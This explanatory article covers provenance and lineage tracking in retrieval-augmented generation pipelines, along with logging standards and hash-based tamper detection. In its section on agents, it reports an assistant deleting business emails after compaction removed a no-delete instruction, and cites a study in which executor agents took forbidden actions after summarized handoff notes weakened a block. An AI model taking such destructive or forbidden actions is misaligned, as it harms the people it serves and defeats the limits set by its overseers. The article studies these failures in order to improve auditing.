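# Provenance and Lineage Tracking in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Pipelines

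## What are a retrieval-augmented pipeline, provenance and lineage?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up passages in an outside collection when a question is asked, and a language model answers from them. *ContextNest* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents read, traces the technique to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. Organisations use RAG because a model's training stops at some date and seldom covers their internal documents, and because replacing a file is much easier than removing a fact from a trained model. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to operate such systems, cites a figure of 60 percent for the share of enterprise language-model systems that use some form of RAG.

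When a retrieval-augmented pipeline gives a wrong answer, someone will want to know which version of which document led to it. Provenance and lineage are the terms for the information needed to trace this. Both terms predate language models and fit them imperfectly.

### From documents to an answer

The work has two phases. Indexing happens in advance and prepares the documents for search. Answering happens each time a question arrives.

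Indexing starts when programs collect files from shared drives, databases and websites, either on a schedule or when a source signals a change. A parser then turns each file into plain text, for example by extracting the words from a PDF, running character recognition on a scan or transcribing a recording. The software can also keep facts about the file at this point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the source address, page number, section title and timestamp, which later steps can use for filtering and citation.

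Most documents are too long to search as single units, so the next step splits them into chunks, which the system stores and retrieves whole. Chunks are often a few hundred words or shorter. The regulatory-compliance system in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) used chunks of 500 to 800 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The index stores the embedding with the chunk's text and any facts about the file that the earlier steps preserved. The embedding model usually processes each chunk separately. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an alternative called late chunking, in which the model processes the whole document first and that single pass produces the chunk embeddings.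 With late chunking, whether a search finds a chunk depends partly on text outside that chunk.

The system may first rewrite a question into one or more search queries. It embeds the query and looks for the chunks with the nearest embeddings, often combining this with a keyword search. The retrieved chunks are called passages. A reranker, usually a slower model that processes the question and a passage together, then scores the passages, and the system keeps only the best. It combines these with the instructions and the question to form the context, which is all the text the model receives. In the compliance system, the retrieved material typically came to 15,000 to 25,000 tokens, or roughly 20 to 50 chunks at that chunk size. Two citations under an answer may therefore cover only a small part of what the model received.

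The model generates the answer one token at a time, based on the context and the tokens before it. In many systems, the same model also writes the citations. *ProvenAI* (2026), a research system for tracing evidence, prompts the model to add short inline tags, such as R0 and R1, that link claims to retrieved passages. The model generates these tags the same way it generates the rest of the answer. *LMLineage* (2026), which proposes a way to trace sentences to their sources from outside the model, therefore treats citations as claims that can be unfaithful to what the model used.

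Some systems only return an answer, while others contain an agent, a model that can call tools such as a search engine or a payment system. An agent may search several times, choosing each query based on earlier results, and may then act on what it found, for example by sending a message, changing a record or charging an account.

### Provenance and lineage

Usage of "provenance" and "lineage" varies. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, treat lineage as another name for provenance. For Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, lineage covers sources, transformations and destinations, while provenance is the wider record of origin, ownership and custody, which includes lineage.

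For RAG, it helps to define the two terms more narrowly. The provenance of an item is where it came from, who produced it and which version it is. The lineage of an answer is the chain of steps from the source documents to that answer, and a lineage record is the stored data from which someone can reconstruct the chain for one answer or action. A chunk has a provenance even if the system never retrieves it, but lineage begins to matter only when the system produces something. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "decision–action lineage" for lineage that extends past the answer to the decision and action that follow.

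For database queries, a simpler case than retrieval-augmented generation, *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced a result's existence. Where-provenance is the location from which the query copied a value.

Cheney and colleagues illustrate the difference with a travel website that keeps one table of agencies and another of tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour, and one row of the result is BayTours with its number. BayTours has a single row in the agency table and two boat tours in the other, to Santa Cruz and to Monterey. The agency row combined with either tour is enough to put BayTours in the result, so its why-provenance consists of two sets:

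{agency row, Santa Cruz tour} and {agency row, Monterey tour}

Each set is a "witness", a part of the data sufficient to produce the result. The where-provenance of the phone number is one cell in the agency table. It includes no tour, although BayTours would not be in the result without a boat tour. Even in a very short query, then, the data that influences a result can differ from the data copied into it. Deleting the Santa Cruz tour changes nothing, because the Monterey tour still suffices, so a test that removes one source at a time would miss the influence of both tours.

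Databases can produce provenance in two ways, which Cheney and colleagues call eager and lazy. An eager system carries annotations along while the query runs, which takes extra time and storage. A lazy system works out the provenance from the source data, the output and the query only when someone requests it. This adds no overhead while the query runs, but it fails if the source data is no longer available.

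The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published *PROV-DM* (2013), a vocabulary for provenance that is not tied to databases. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a chunk or an answer. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. For example, an embedding run uses chunks and generates embeddings. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The word is broader here than in "AI agent".

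The standard's treatment of versions bears directly on RAG. In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a web page that people edit over time is one entity, and each version is a separate entity, linked to the page in general as a "specialization" of it. The primer includes an example in which a reader quotes a fact from an article before the author changes that fact. The reader's record refers to the earlier version, so an accurate account has to keep the two versions apart.

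PROV also defines derivation, its term for one entity coming from another. Suppose an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but people would not ordinarily regard the painting as derived from that paint. W3C concludes that derivation requires both a chain of usage and generation and some influence. The standard does not specify how to establish that influence. A RAG pipeline's log can likewise show that a passage entered the context and that an answer came out, but not that the passage influenced the answer.

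### Why a language model breaks the database picture

A database query is an explicit function of its inputs. Anyone with the query and the data can work out which rows produced a result, because each operation (selecting rows, joining tables, dropping columns) has a rule for passing provenance along. Provenance can also depend on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues show two queries that always return the same output but differ in where-provenance, because one copies the agency's name from the agency table and the other copies it from the table of tours.

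A language model has no equivalent of the query text. Engineers with the model's weights can inspect every arithmetic operation in a run, but the operations are not labelled with rules such as "copy this cell". Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) conclude in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* that because the underlying computation is unknown, their method cannot track provenance through it and must reverse-engineer the answer afterwards.

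The context is also not the only input. A simple notation makes the contrast plain. A query result is

*r* = *Q*(*D*),

where *Q* is the query, written out in full, and *D* is the database. An answer is closer to

*a* = *M*(*θ*, *C*, *s*),

where *C* is the context, *s* stands for any random choices during generation and *θ* is the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed. Whatever the model absorbed from its training data sits in *θ*, with no row or page to point to. Xu and colleagues accordingly describe RAG as a blend of this built-in knowledge with retrieved data. If an answer matches a passage, the model may have taken it from the passage, from training, or from both, and the match alone cannot distinguish these cases.

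Randomness seems to be a smaller difficulty. Xu and colleagues warn that the same question may retrieve different documents or yield different responses from one run to the next. Lin and colleagues measured part of this variation by running question–text pairs 50 times each with random sampling switched off. The exact wording varied about 1 to 7 percent of the time, and the meaning varied less often. They kept the text fixed, so they did not measure variation in the search.

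One could ask the model which passages it relied on. Lin and colleagues tested this with three models on five datasets. They had each model list the sentences that contributed to an answer, then asked the question again with only those sentences as context. This reproduced the original answer 74 percent of the time for GPT-4o, 65 percent for GPT-4o mini and 53 percent for Gemini 2 Flash. These models are old, and newer ones may well score higher. The main reason for caution would remain, though, because the list is itself generated and is not guaranteed to reflect the computation behind the answer. Even when the listed sentences reproduce the answer, this shows only that they are sufficient for it, like one witness among several in the BayTours example.

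### Five relations between a source and an answer

The phrase "the source of the answer" therefore covers at least five different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Relation | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The index held the source, and a search could have returned it, when the question arrived | A dated snapshot or change history of the index, with the access rules in force |
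| Shown | Text from the source was in the context | The exact context sent to the model, with an identifier for each passage |
| Cited | The answer names the source or links to it | The answer as delivered, and a mapping from each citation to a document version |
| Supporting | The content of the source backs the statement | A comparison of the statement with the source text in the relevant version |
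| Causal | The source influenced what the model generated | A test of how the output changes when the source is absent or altered, or comparable evidence from inside the model |

Ordinary logging covers some of the rows in this table. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that apply while a model is running, defines retrieval provenance logging as a record of which documents the system retrieved, what content it passed to the model and which citations the model produced. Retrieval falls between "available" and "shown" because a reranker can discard a retrieved passage before the model receives it. A complete log would establish what the model was shown and what it cited, but not support or cause.

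A relation can also hold without the one before it. A model can cite a document that was never in its context, or fail to cite a passage that shaped its answer. A passage can support the answer without having been retrieved. A document can influence the answer without being in the index if it was part of the model's training data.

An invented example shows how much these differences can matter. A bank uses an assistant to answer questions about its internal policies. Version 3 of the fee policy sets a late fee of $35. Version 4 lowers it to $25 from 1 July, but the bank doesn't refresh the index until 9 July. On 3 July the assistant answers "$35" and cites "Fee Policy", and an agent posts the charge to a customer's account. A week later someone opens the citation link and finds version 4, with a fee of $25.

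On 3 July, the assistant had access to version 3 of the policy but not version 4, which was already in force. The citation doesn't specify a version, so its link opens the current text. Version 3 supports the assistant's answer, but version 4 contradicts it. A reviewer who follows the link on 10 July could easily conclude that the model made up the figure, even though the passage in its context may have contained that exact figure.

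The context probably contained version 3, but this is unproven unless the bank kept a copy of what the model received. The cause of the error is even harder to establish, because the figure could have come from the version 3 passage, from another document in the index that repeated the old fee, or from the model's training. The customer is owed $10 in every case, but the repair depends on the source. If the model took the fee from the old passage, refreshing the index sooner would probably have prevented the charge. If it took the fee from training, the bank might still have charged $35 even if it had refreshed the index on 1 July.

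## Where does a pipeline lose track of its sources?

The bank in the late-fee example cannot prove what its assistant received on 3 July unless it kept a copy. Most pipelines have several similar gaps, because each step tends to pass on only what the next one needs. A search needs text and embeddings but works just as well without the author's name, so the name can disappear without anyone noticing.

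Someone can repair a loss later if the step's inputs still exist and rerunning the step gives the same output. Parsing a file twice with the same software should give the same text, but a language model may summarize the file differently the second time. The table applies this test to each step, and its last three rows cover systems with agents.

| Step | What disappears | Can someone restore it afterwards? |
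|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Page numbers, table layout, author, version | Yes, from the original file, if the organisation kept that version |
| Chunking | The heading, definition or exception that qualified a sentence | Yes, from the parsed text |
| Deduplication | The other places where the same text appeared | Only by searching an archive of all the files |
| Index update | The earlier text under the same identifier | Only from a backup or a version archive |
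| Reranking and truncation | The candidates that never reached the model | Only from a log, or by repeating the search on an unchanged index |
| Summarizing | The source of each statement | In part, by matching the summary against the sources |
| Generation | The link between each claim and its passages | Support, yes, if the passages survive; influence, only by testing with the exact context |
| Compaction | Earlier passages, results and instructions | Only if the system kept the full history |
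| Memory | The origin of a stored note | Rarely, unless the system recorded it when writing the note |
| Handoff | Who established what, and on which conditions | Only if the system kept the messages and the links between them |

### From the file to the index

Parsers discard some material on purpose. In *ReqGenX*, Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) removed cover pages, tables of contents, headers, footers and page numbers from seven software specifications before splitting the text into short statements. A footer repeated on every page would only add noise to search, but cover pages and footers often give a document's author, version and date. The researchers stored document and section details separately and compared the result with the original by hand. They also left out specifications with substantive tables or figures, because these have no stable reading order. A company's pipeline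 can seldom exclude such documents, and the "25" in a fee table means little once the parser has separated it from its row and column labels.

In Xu and colleagues' account of data operations, a system verifies the converted files before it stores them in a data lake (a central store that several applications can share) and indexes whatever has changed. It checks the files for quality, completeness, recency, consistency and uniqueness. Completeness includes the timestamp, author and source, so the check would catch a missing author while the file is still at hand. Xu and colleagues concede that such checks would usually take too long for outside sources that the system queries live. A web page fetched while the system answers a question can therefore reach the model unchecked, and may have changed by the time anyone looks for it.

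Chunking separates sentences from the text needed to understand them. One specification in *ReqGenX* states that the product uses a graphics library named Qt, then adds, "It must run with all the operating systems that Qt supports." After the split, the second sentence still begins with "It", but the product is mentioned in a different chunk. Chunking can also separate an exception from its rule. If one chunk holds a bank's $25 fee and the next holds the exemption for student accounts, a search may return the first without the second. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a small overlap between neighbouring chunks, which helps with an exception in the next sentence but not with a heading three pages earlier.

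Accurate chunks can still omit much of their source. Ayon and colleagues used a language model to rewrite text as separate statements. These were faithful to their sources, with median scores typically between 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1, but coverage of the source ranged from 35.6 to 93.5 percent. Ordinary chunking by length keeps all the words and loses only the connections between them.

Deduplication, the fifth verification check, removes provenance almost by definition. Suppose the same paragraph on late fees appears in a bank's policy manual and on a help page. If the system keeps only the help-page copy, every later citation points to the less authoritative source, and the record no longer shows that the manual contained the text. When the bank deletes the help page, the paragraph may disappear from the index even though it is still in the manual.

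Near-duplicates are riskier. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) tested a method that groups sentences when the words they share make up at least half of all their distinct words. "The late fee is $35" and "The late fee is $25" share four of six, so they could end up in one group. The method keeps the identifiers of every sentence in the group, and an answer that uses the surviving sentence cites them all. Deduplication can therefore preserve origins, but the list of sources gets longer.

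When a document changes, the usual pipeline embeds it again. According to *ContextNest*, it then either overwrites the old chunks or uses chunk identifiers to detect duplicates. A log entry from last month that names "chunk 4821" may now point to different text. Xu and colleagues propose archiving old versions in the data lake and giving every modification a version. The archive preserves the text but does not show which version the index held at a given time.

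### From the search to the answer

The next loss happens in the application's code. *Data Lineage for AI Systems*, a practitioner's article on tianpan.co, describes a common pattern in which the database returns five chunks with identifiers, scores and timestamps, and the application joins the texts into one string and drops the rest. The article gives no measurements to support this point. The index still has the provenance, but the model cannot cite identifiers it never received.

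Rerankers and length limits then cut the list of candidates. If the answer is wrong, a developer will want to know whether the search missed the right passage or a later step dropped it. A log of calls to outside services can often settle this. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs, which hold one record for each call to a language model, embedding model, vector database or reranking service. The raw records do not identify the pipeline stage, and the call that rewrites a question can look much like the call that answers it. The paper's tool, RAGLog, sorts the calls into stages by fixed rules and uses a language model for unfamiliar cases. The log doesn't show truncation inside the application, which makes no outside call, but a developer can find it by comparing the reranker's output with the text the model received.

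They examined 1,500 runs of five open-source pipelines and found at least one faulty stage in 37 percent. More than a third of these faulty runs still gave a correct answer. In one of their examples, an employee asks what GDPR stands for, the search misses the section that defines it, and the model answers correctly from its training. Of the 357 runs with wrong answers, 71 percent had a fault before the final generation step. These were faults in processing rather than gaps in records, and the pipelines were not in commercial use, but the results show that a final answer is weak evidence of whether the earlier steps worked. Even with the calls logged, RAGLog diagnosed faults imperfectly, scoring 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed faults and false alarms.

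The damage is easier to measure in systems that shorten the retrieved passages before the model receives them. Mody gave a language model the same questions with the full passages, with selected sentences, and with another model's summary. An automatic evaluator then judged whether each citation supported its sentence. On 944 questions, the summaries averaged about 8 percent of the original length. Citation precision, the share of citations that passed the test, was 0.86 when judged against the summaries and 0.12 when judged against the original sources. Mody uses the term "attribution laundering" for crediting a claim because it agrees with a summary that nobody has traced to a source.

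The comparison with 0.86 probably overstates the loss. Citations to the full passages scored only 0.51, and citations to selected sentences scored about the same. The low score for summaries also combines problems in the summaries with errors in identifying their sources, since Mody had to guess the sources afterwards by matching each summary to individual snippets. That matching found at least one supporting snippet for 41 percent of the summary units. It would have missed a summary sentence that combined two sources, and the same evaluator both chose the matches and graded the citations, with no human check. But an investigator would have to do roughly the same matching if the system had stored only the summaries.

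The list of sources can shrink one last time after generation. *MegaMem* (2026), a retrieval system for very large collections, finalizes the answer and then removes documents that do not directly support it from the list. This cut the list from 5.00 documents to 2.31 on average and left answer quality unchanged. Readers get a more precise list, but an operator who stores only that list loses the record of more than half of the original documents, any of which may have influenced the wording.

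### What agents add

An agent's context mixes retrieved passages with instructions, user messages, tool results and the agent's own earlier output. *LMLineage* tries to separate these sources afterwards by comparing each output sentence with parts of the input. On answers by three models to ten web questions in Chinese, it identified the right kind of source (the user, the web or the model's own knowledge) for only 66 to 79 percent of sentences, though this is still useful for an investigation.

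Matching each sentence of an answer to similar passages would probably miss some sources when an agent searches more than once. If a passage from the first search mentions a regulation, the agent may look up that regulation and quote only the document it finds there. The first passage determined what the agent looked for, but no sentence in the answer resembles that passage.

Long tasks also outgrow the context. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual remedy, compaction, in which the agent pauses while a language model summarizes the work so far, then resumes with the summary in place of the original context. Agent systems now compact routinely, well before the context is full. Passages and their identifiers disappear unless the summary repeats them. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took long tasks that agents had completed, compacted the context partway through, and tested whether an agent could still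 finish. Accuracy averaged 56.7 percent across twelve models, and the best, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5 percent. The benchmark did not measure lost sources, but a summary that omits facts the task needs has probably omitted their origin as well.

Compaction can also remove instructions. *LMLineage* recounts a publicly reported incident in which an assistant with access to a mailbox deleted business emails after compaction had removed the instruction not to delete. Afterwards there was no objective way to tell what else had been removed. Some repair is possible if the system keeps the full history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) splits each summary into entries, searches the agent's earlier observations for evidence and deletes the entries that have none. This made agents more reliable in all four settings tested, but it cannot restore what the summary left out.

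Memory extends the problem beyond one task, because an agent may save a note and retrieve it weeks later alongside real documents. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), such a note may come from a user, a document, a tool, another agent or the agent's own reflections, and if the system stores it without its source, only its wording can be checked later. For example, Xu and colleagues describe a tax assistant designed to store a tax professional's feedback on a mistake about capital gains tax and apply it to similar cases. If the professional was wrong, or the law has since changed, later advice depends on a remark that may look like any other passage.

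When one agent hands a finding to another, the handoff note can keep the fact but omit that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, ran 1,296 synthetic episodes in which a reviewer agent correctly found that some condition, such as a missing security approval, blocked an action. A handoff note then passed the finding to an executor agent, which had no access to the full policy. When the note stated the block directly, the executor always obeyed it. After several rounds of summarizing, 97.2 percent of notes no longer presented the block as binding, and the executor took the forbidden action in 31.9 percent of episodes. When the note described the approval as something for someone else to settle, the executor took the forbidden action 60.8 percent of the time.

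Sun and colleagues had told the executor to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, so a more cautious agent would probably have done better. In a separate test on damaged notes, a prompt to check authorization cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, even though 95.3 percent of the notes stayed damaged, so an agent can act correctly on a damaged record. Restoring the full description of the block reduced forbidden actions to zero, but that required the original finding.

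Ordinary logs often omit the handoff between agents. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which then calls an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call but not who started the task. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) tested how well investigators could identify the agent responsible for an incident. In one group of tests, they scored zero with the systems' native records and between 83.3 and 100 percent with records that also linked each result to the agent that used it. Agents also seem unreliable at tracking lineage themselves. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), chains of agents preserved complete lineage in 178 of 840 cases, or about 21 percent.

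### An action without a citation

These losses can combine so that an action depends on a passage no answer cited. Suppose a customer asks the bank to waive a $25 late fee. The agent's first search returns an old memo that lets staff waive one fee a year. The agent checks the account, finds no earlier waiver and issues the refund through a payment tool. Compaction then shortens the memo to "customer qualifies". The final message confirms the refund and cites the fee policy for the amount, but doesn't cite the memo.

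Suppose an agent's first search returns a bank memo that influences a payment, but the agent's final answer correctly cites another source and doesn't mention the memo. The payment command typically has fields for the account and the amount, but none for a source unless the designers add one. If the bank withdrew the memo last year, a reviewer who checks every citation will find nothing wrong. To find the memo, the reviewer needs a record of the first search's results and the context at the moment of payment, because repeating the search later may not return the same results.

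### How common are these losses in practice?

The largest study of systems in public use, *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025), concerns web search. It compared the pages in providers' search logs with the pages cited in about 14,000 answers from 11 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models in March and April 2025. Perplexity's models read a median of 10 relevant sites and cited 5. Google's models included no links in the text of 92 percent of their answers.

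OpenAI's models appeared to do best, with a median of two sites read and two cited. Strauss and colleagues suspect this is because the provider's logs mainly included pages that the answer cited. About 7 percent of the citations pointed to pages missing from the logs. An outside auditor who relied on those logs could mistake an incomplete record for nearly perfect attribution. All these models are now old, and the study does not cover what the providers stored internally.

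There is little evidence from inside organisations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their environments. Tracing an action to a document is a different task and may well be harder. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) reports interviews with 13 practitioners, whose systems were mostly prototypes. They named data preprocessing as a key difficulty, but the study did not count missing records.

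For the rest, the only evidence is practitioners' accounts. tianpan.co claims, without data, that most production systems record response times, token counts and errors but not the text the model received. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues observed in 2025 that operations tools concentrated on models and prompts and gave little support for data. More recently, Darapaneni and colleagues described tools as converging on metadata that stays with each chunk from index to response. None of these sources measured how often operators fail to produce the passages behind a particular answer when asked.

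### Does plain RAG lack versions, authorship and audit trails?

*ContextNest* argues that a standard RAG architecture does not provide provenance, version identity, integrity checks, repeatable selection, traceability or a way to reconstruct past states. It defines that architecture narrowly, as an index over chunked documents from which a search returns the closest matches. Such an index stores an embedding, an identifier and some text for each chunk. It does not require an author or a version, and it does not reveal later changes.

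Under that definition, the claim is true almost by construction, because *ContextNest* acknowledges that real deployments may add metadata, snapshots, access controls and versioned indexes, but classes all of these as external to RAG. The claim therefore does not show that deployed systems lack them. Other descriptions treat some of these features as part of RAG. The practical pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* keeps timestamps and authorship at indexing, passes source, address and date to the model with each passage, and lists attribution and logging among its seven stages.

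*Beyond Training* reviewed the retrieval services of Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that all four offer some form of source attribution. The case against plain RAG is therefore weakest on authorship and origin, since a team can get at least a source address without building anything. However, the address does not identify a version of the document, as the bank's citation link showed. None of the four vendors provides cryptographic proof of where the stored documents came from, so an operator who needs to detect later changes to them has to add that protection separately.

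## What must be recorded to reconstruct an answer, and when can the record be trusted?

An investigation into the bank's $35 late fee would probably start from the charge on the customer's account. The investigator has to trace the charge to the agent's request, the request to the passages in the context, and each passage to a version of a document. A lineage record needs data for each step and identifiers that join the steps. The investigator also needs reason to believe that nobody has altered the record since, which requires separate mechanisms.

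### A record in three parts

The bank writes the ingestion part of the record once for each chunk, when it indexes a document, and the other two parts for every request. The table shows the record for the answer of 3 July, with invented values. It abbreviates each hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text or file.

| Part | Field | Value for the late-fee answer |
|---|---|---|
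| Ingestion | Chunk identifier | fees-v3-014 |
| | Source and version | policies/fees.pdf, version 3 |
| | Hashes of the file and of the chunk's text | 4be1…, c07a… |
| | Parser and chunker settings | Parser 2.3 with table headings; 600 tokens, overlap of 60 |
| | Embedding model | embed-large, release 5 |
| Retrieval | Request identifier and time | q-7731, 3 July, 10:42 |
| | Query as rewritten | "late payment fee amount" |
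| | Access filter | Policies open to retail staff |
| | Index snapshot | idx-0625, built on 25 June |
| | All candidates with scores | 50 chunks, including fees-v3-014 (0.91) and help-208 (0.88) |
| | Passages in the context, in order | 8 chunks, with fees-v3-014 in third place and without help-208 |
| Generation and action | Exact context | Stored copy, hash e93d… |
| | Model requested and model served | assistant-large; assistant-large, release of 2 June |
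| | Prompt version and settings | Prompt 12; random sampling off |
| | Output and citations | "$35", citing fees-v3-014 |
| | Tool call as proposed and as executed | Post a fee of $35; the same |
| | Approval | None; rule 7 lets the agent post fees under $50 |
| | Result | Transaction t-5582 |

With this record, the bank can now prove that the model received version 3 of the policy. It can also prove that a help page repeating the old fee was among the candidates, but that the reranker discarded it. If none of the other seven passages mentions a late fee, the figure came from either the version 3 passage or the model's training, and the bank cannot tell which from the record.

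Some of the fields are useful mainly for diagnosing failures. The rewritten query matters because the search ran on that text, not on the user's question. The access filter can explain why a search missed an indexed document. Parser settings let someone reproduce the chunk from the original file and check whether a table lost its headings during parsing.

The two entries for the tool call come from *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a prototype for logging agents' actions. Its format separately records the action the model proposed, the command that ran, and the effect. It also has fields for the rules a guardrail checked, any human approval, the sources the agent consumed and their hashes, the versions of the agent's code, and the agent that delegated the task. Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search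 of a plain log for guardrail checks returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant, while a lookup by field returned just that entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the incident and wrote the queries, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it may contain private material, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog for recording how AI agents produce code, includes it along with prompts, replies and tool results. The reasoning is useful as a lead when tracing sources, since it may mention a document that the answer doesn't cite. But it is generated text, so it has the same weakness as a model's own list of the passages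 it used.

Kainan and Hershman most emphasize the link from an outcome back to the sessions that produced it. A developer who starts from a piece of code cannot find the right transcript if no transcript identifies that code. Similarly, unless the bank's payment transaction t-5582 includes the request identifier q-7731, an investigator would have to search the logs by time and amount and hope for a single match.

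### Which standards carry which part?

No existing standard covers the whole record. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation, comes closest for the parts written at request time. It represents a request as a trace made of spans, each a timed record of one operation, such as a search. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each model call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend the scheme to agents.

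These conventions have changed quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 replaced the separate event for each message with three fields for the system instructions, input messages and output messages. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. The input field could hold the exact context if the operator fills it.

The conventions are not yet stable. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that as of 21 August the repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release. A bank that adopts the field names now should expect to translate old records later.

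OpenLineage, an open standard for recording how data moves through processing jobs, covers the other end of the pipeline. AWS's *What is OpenLineage?* describes its three basic objects as datasets, jobs, and runs, which are single executions of a job. The bank's indexing program would be a job, each night's execution would be a run, and the policy folder and the index would both be datasets.

OpenLineage fits individual documents less well. In its *Object Model*, a dataset is typically a database table, or an object or directory in cloud storage, and its name comes from its physical location. Versions 3 and 4 of the fee policy would therefore share a name if the bank saved both as policies/fees.pdf. The bank could attach a version number as a "facet", the standard's term for extra metadata.

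Chunks are also harder to trace. If a run reads 10,000 files and writes one index, software that pairs every input with every output will connect each file to the whole index. OpenLineage has a lineage facet that lists the actual connections, and it instructs software to use these instead of the pairing. The facet can also link individual fields, such as columns, but a passage in the middle of a policy is a different unit.

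PROV, a W3C standard since 2013, can describe any of these things, including two versions of one document and the chunk that came from the older one. But because it is meant for every kind of provenance, it has no built-in terms for a search score or a passage's position in the context.

A team could combine all three, using OpenLineage for indexing, OpenTelemetry for the request, and PROV to export the result to an outside auditor. It would still have to choose an identifier for each version of each chunk and use it in every system. If the indexing job records a chunk only by file path and the search span records it only by row number, the team can't link the two records to trace the chunk's lineage.

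### How hashes reveal a change

Anyone with sufficient access can edit any of these records. A bank facing a complaint, for example, has some reason to change "$35" to "$25" in an old file. Hashing makes such edits detectable.

A hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256, the function most of these systems use. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a very different one, and no known computer can find a second input with a given hash. To check the stored context of 3 July, someone recomputes its hash and compares it with the recorded e93d….

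If software saves the same policy again with a new date inside the file, the file's hash changes even though the policy's wording hasn't. The record therefore has one hash for the file and another for the chunk's text. For structured records, the program must always write the fields in the same order and format, or the same data will produce different hashes.

A single hash gives little protection if it sits next to the data, since someone who edits the text can also replace the hash. A hash chain makes this harder by including each entry's hash in the next. In *ContextNest*, which keeps a chain for every document, the chain hash of version *n* is

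*c*ₙ = *H*(*c*ₙ₋₁ : *h*ₙ : *n* : editorₙ : timeₙ),

where *h*ₙ is the hash of that version's content and the colons separate the items. Suppose someone changes the fee in version 3 after version 4 has come out. This changes *h*₃, and with it *c*₃. The stored *c*₄ was computed from the old *c*₃, so it no longer matches. Changing the name of the editor or the date breaks the chain in the same way.

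However, the formula contains no secret, so a person who can write to the entire store can edit version 3 and then recompute *c*₃, *c*₄ and every later hash, leaving a chain with no breaks. To catch this, the bank needs a copy of a recent chain hash somewhere that this person cannot reach.

Copying a hash to an outside party for every event would be slow, so systems batch them with a Merkle tree. Take four records with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The program hashes them in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

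*p* = *H*(*a*, *b*), *q* = *H*(*c*, *d*), root = *H*(*p*, *q*).

Only the root has to go to the outside party. To prove later that the third record belonged to the batch, the bank supplies that record with *d* and *p*. The auditor hashes the record to get *c*, computes *q* from *c* and *d*, computes the root from *p* and *q*, and compares it with the outside copy. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other three records. Each doubling of the batch adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a batch of 1,024 records needs ten hashes.

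Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the two methods by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later entry depended on it. Adding the hashes of completed Merkle batches revealed those changes too. Neither method revealed a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and gives different ones to different people, because each version is internally consistent. Comparing the log with roots already published externally revealed every fork. These results follow closely from the mathematics, so they are mainly evidence that the prototype works as designed.

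The outside copy can go to a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 for 100,000 events, and argue that it makes sense when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for a bank's internal audit. None of these options protects records written since the last outside copy, or anything written after an attacker takes over the machine that writes the log.

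### From a log to evidence

A log helps engineers who trust one another find a fault. Evidence has to persuade someone who may not trust the organisation that kept it, and it can do so only for particular claims. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes stating six things for each claim: the event, the property to be established, the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions, the limitation, and the threat that the mechanism addresses. The claims this gives for the bank's record are narrower than the word "verified" suggests.

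| What the bank holds | What it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A matching hash | The stored context is the one the bank hashed | Whether the policy was in force, and whether the model used it |
| An outside timestamp | The hash existed by a certain time | When the event itself took place |
| A signature | The holder of a certain key signed the record | Whether the signer was honest or had authority |
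| An entry from the logger | The event passed through the logger | Whether other events bypassed it |
| A recorded approval | Someone entered an approval under a given rule | Whether the approver understood the consequences |

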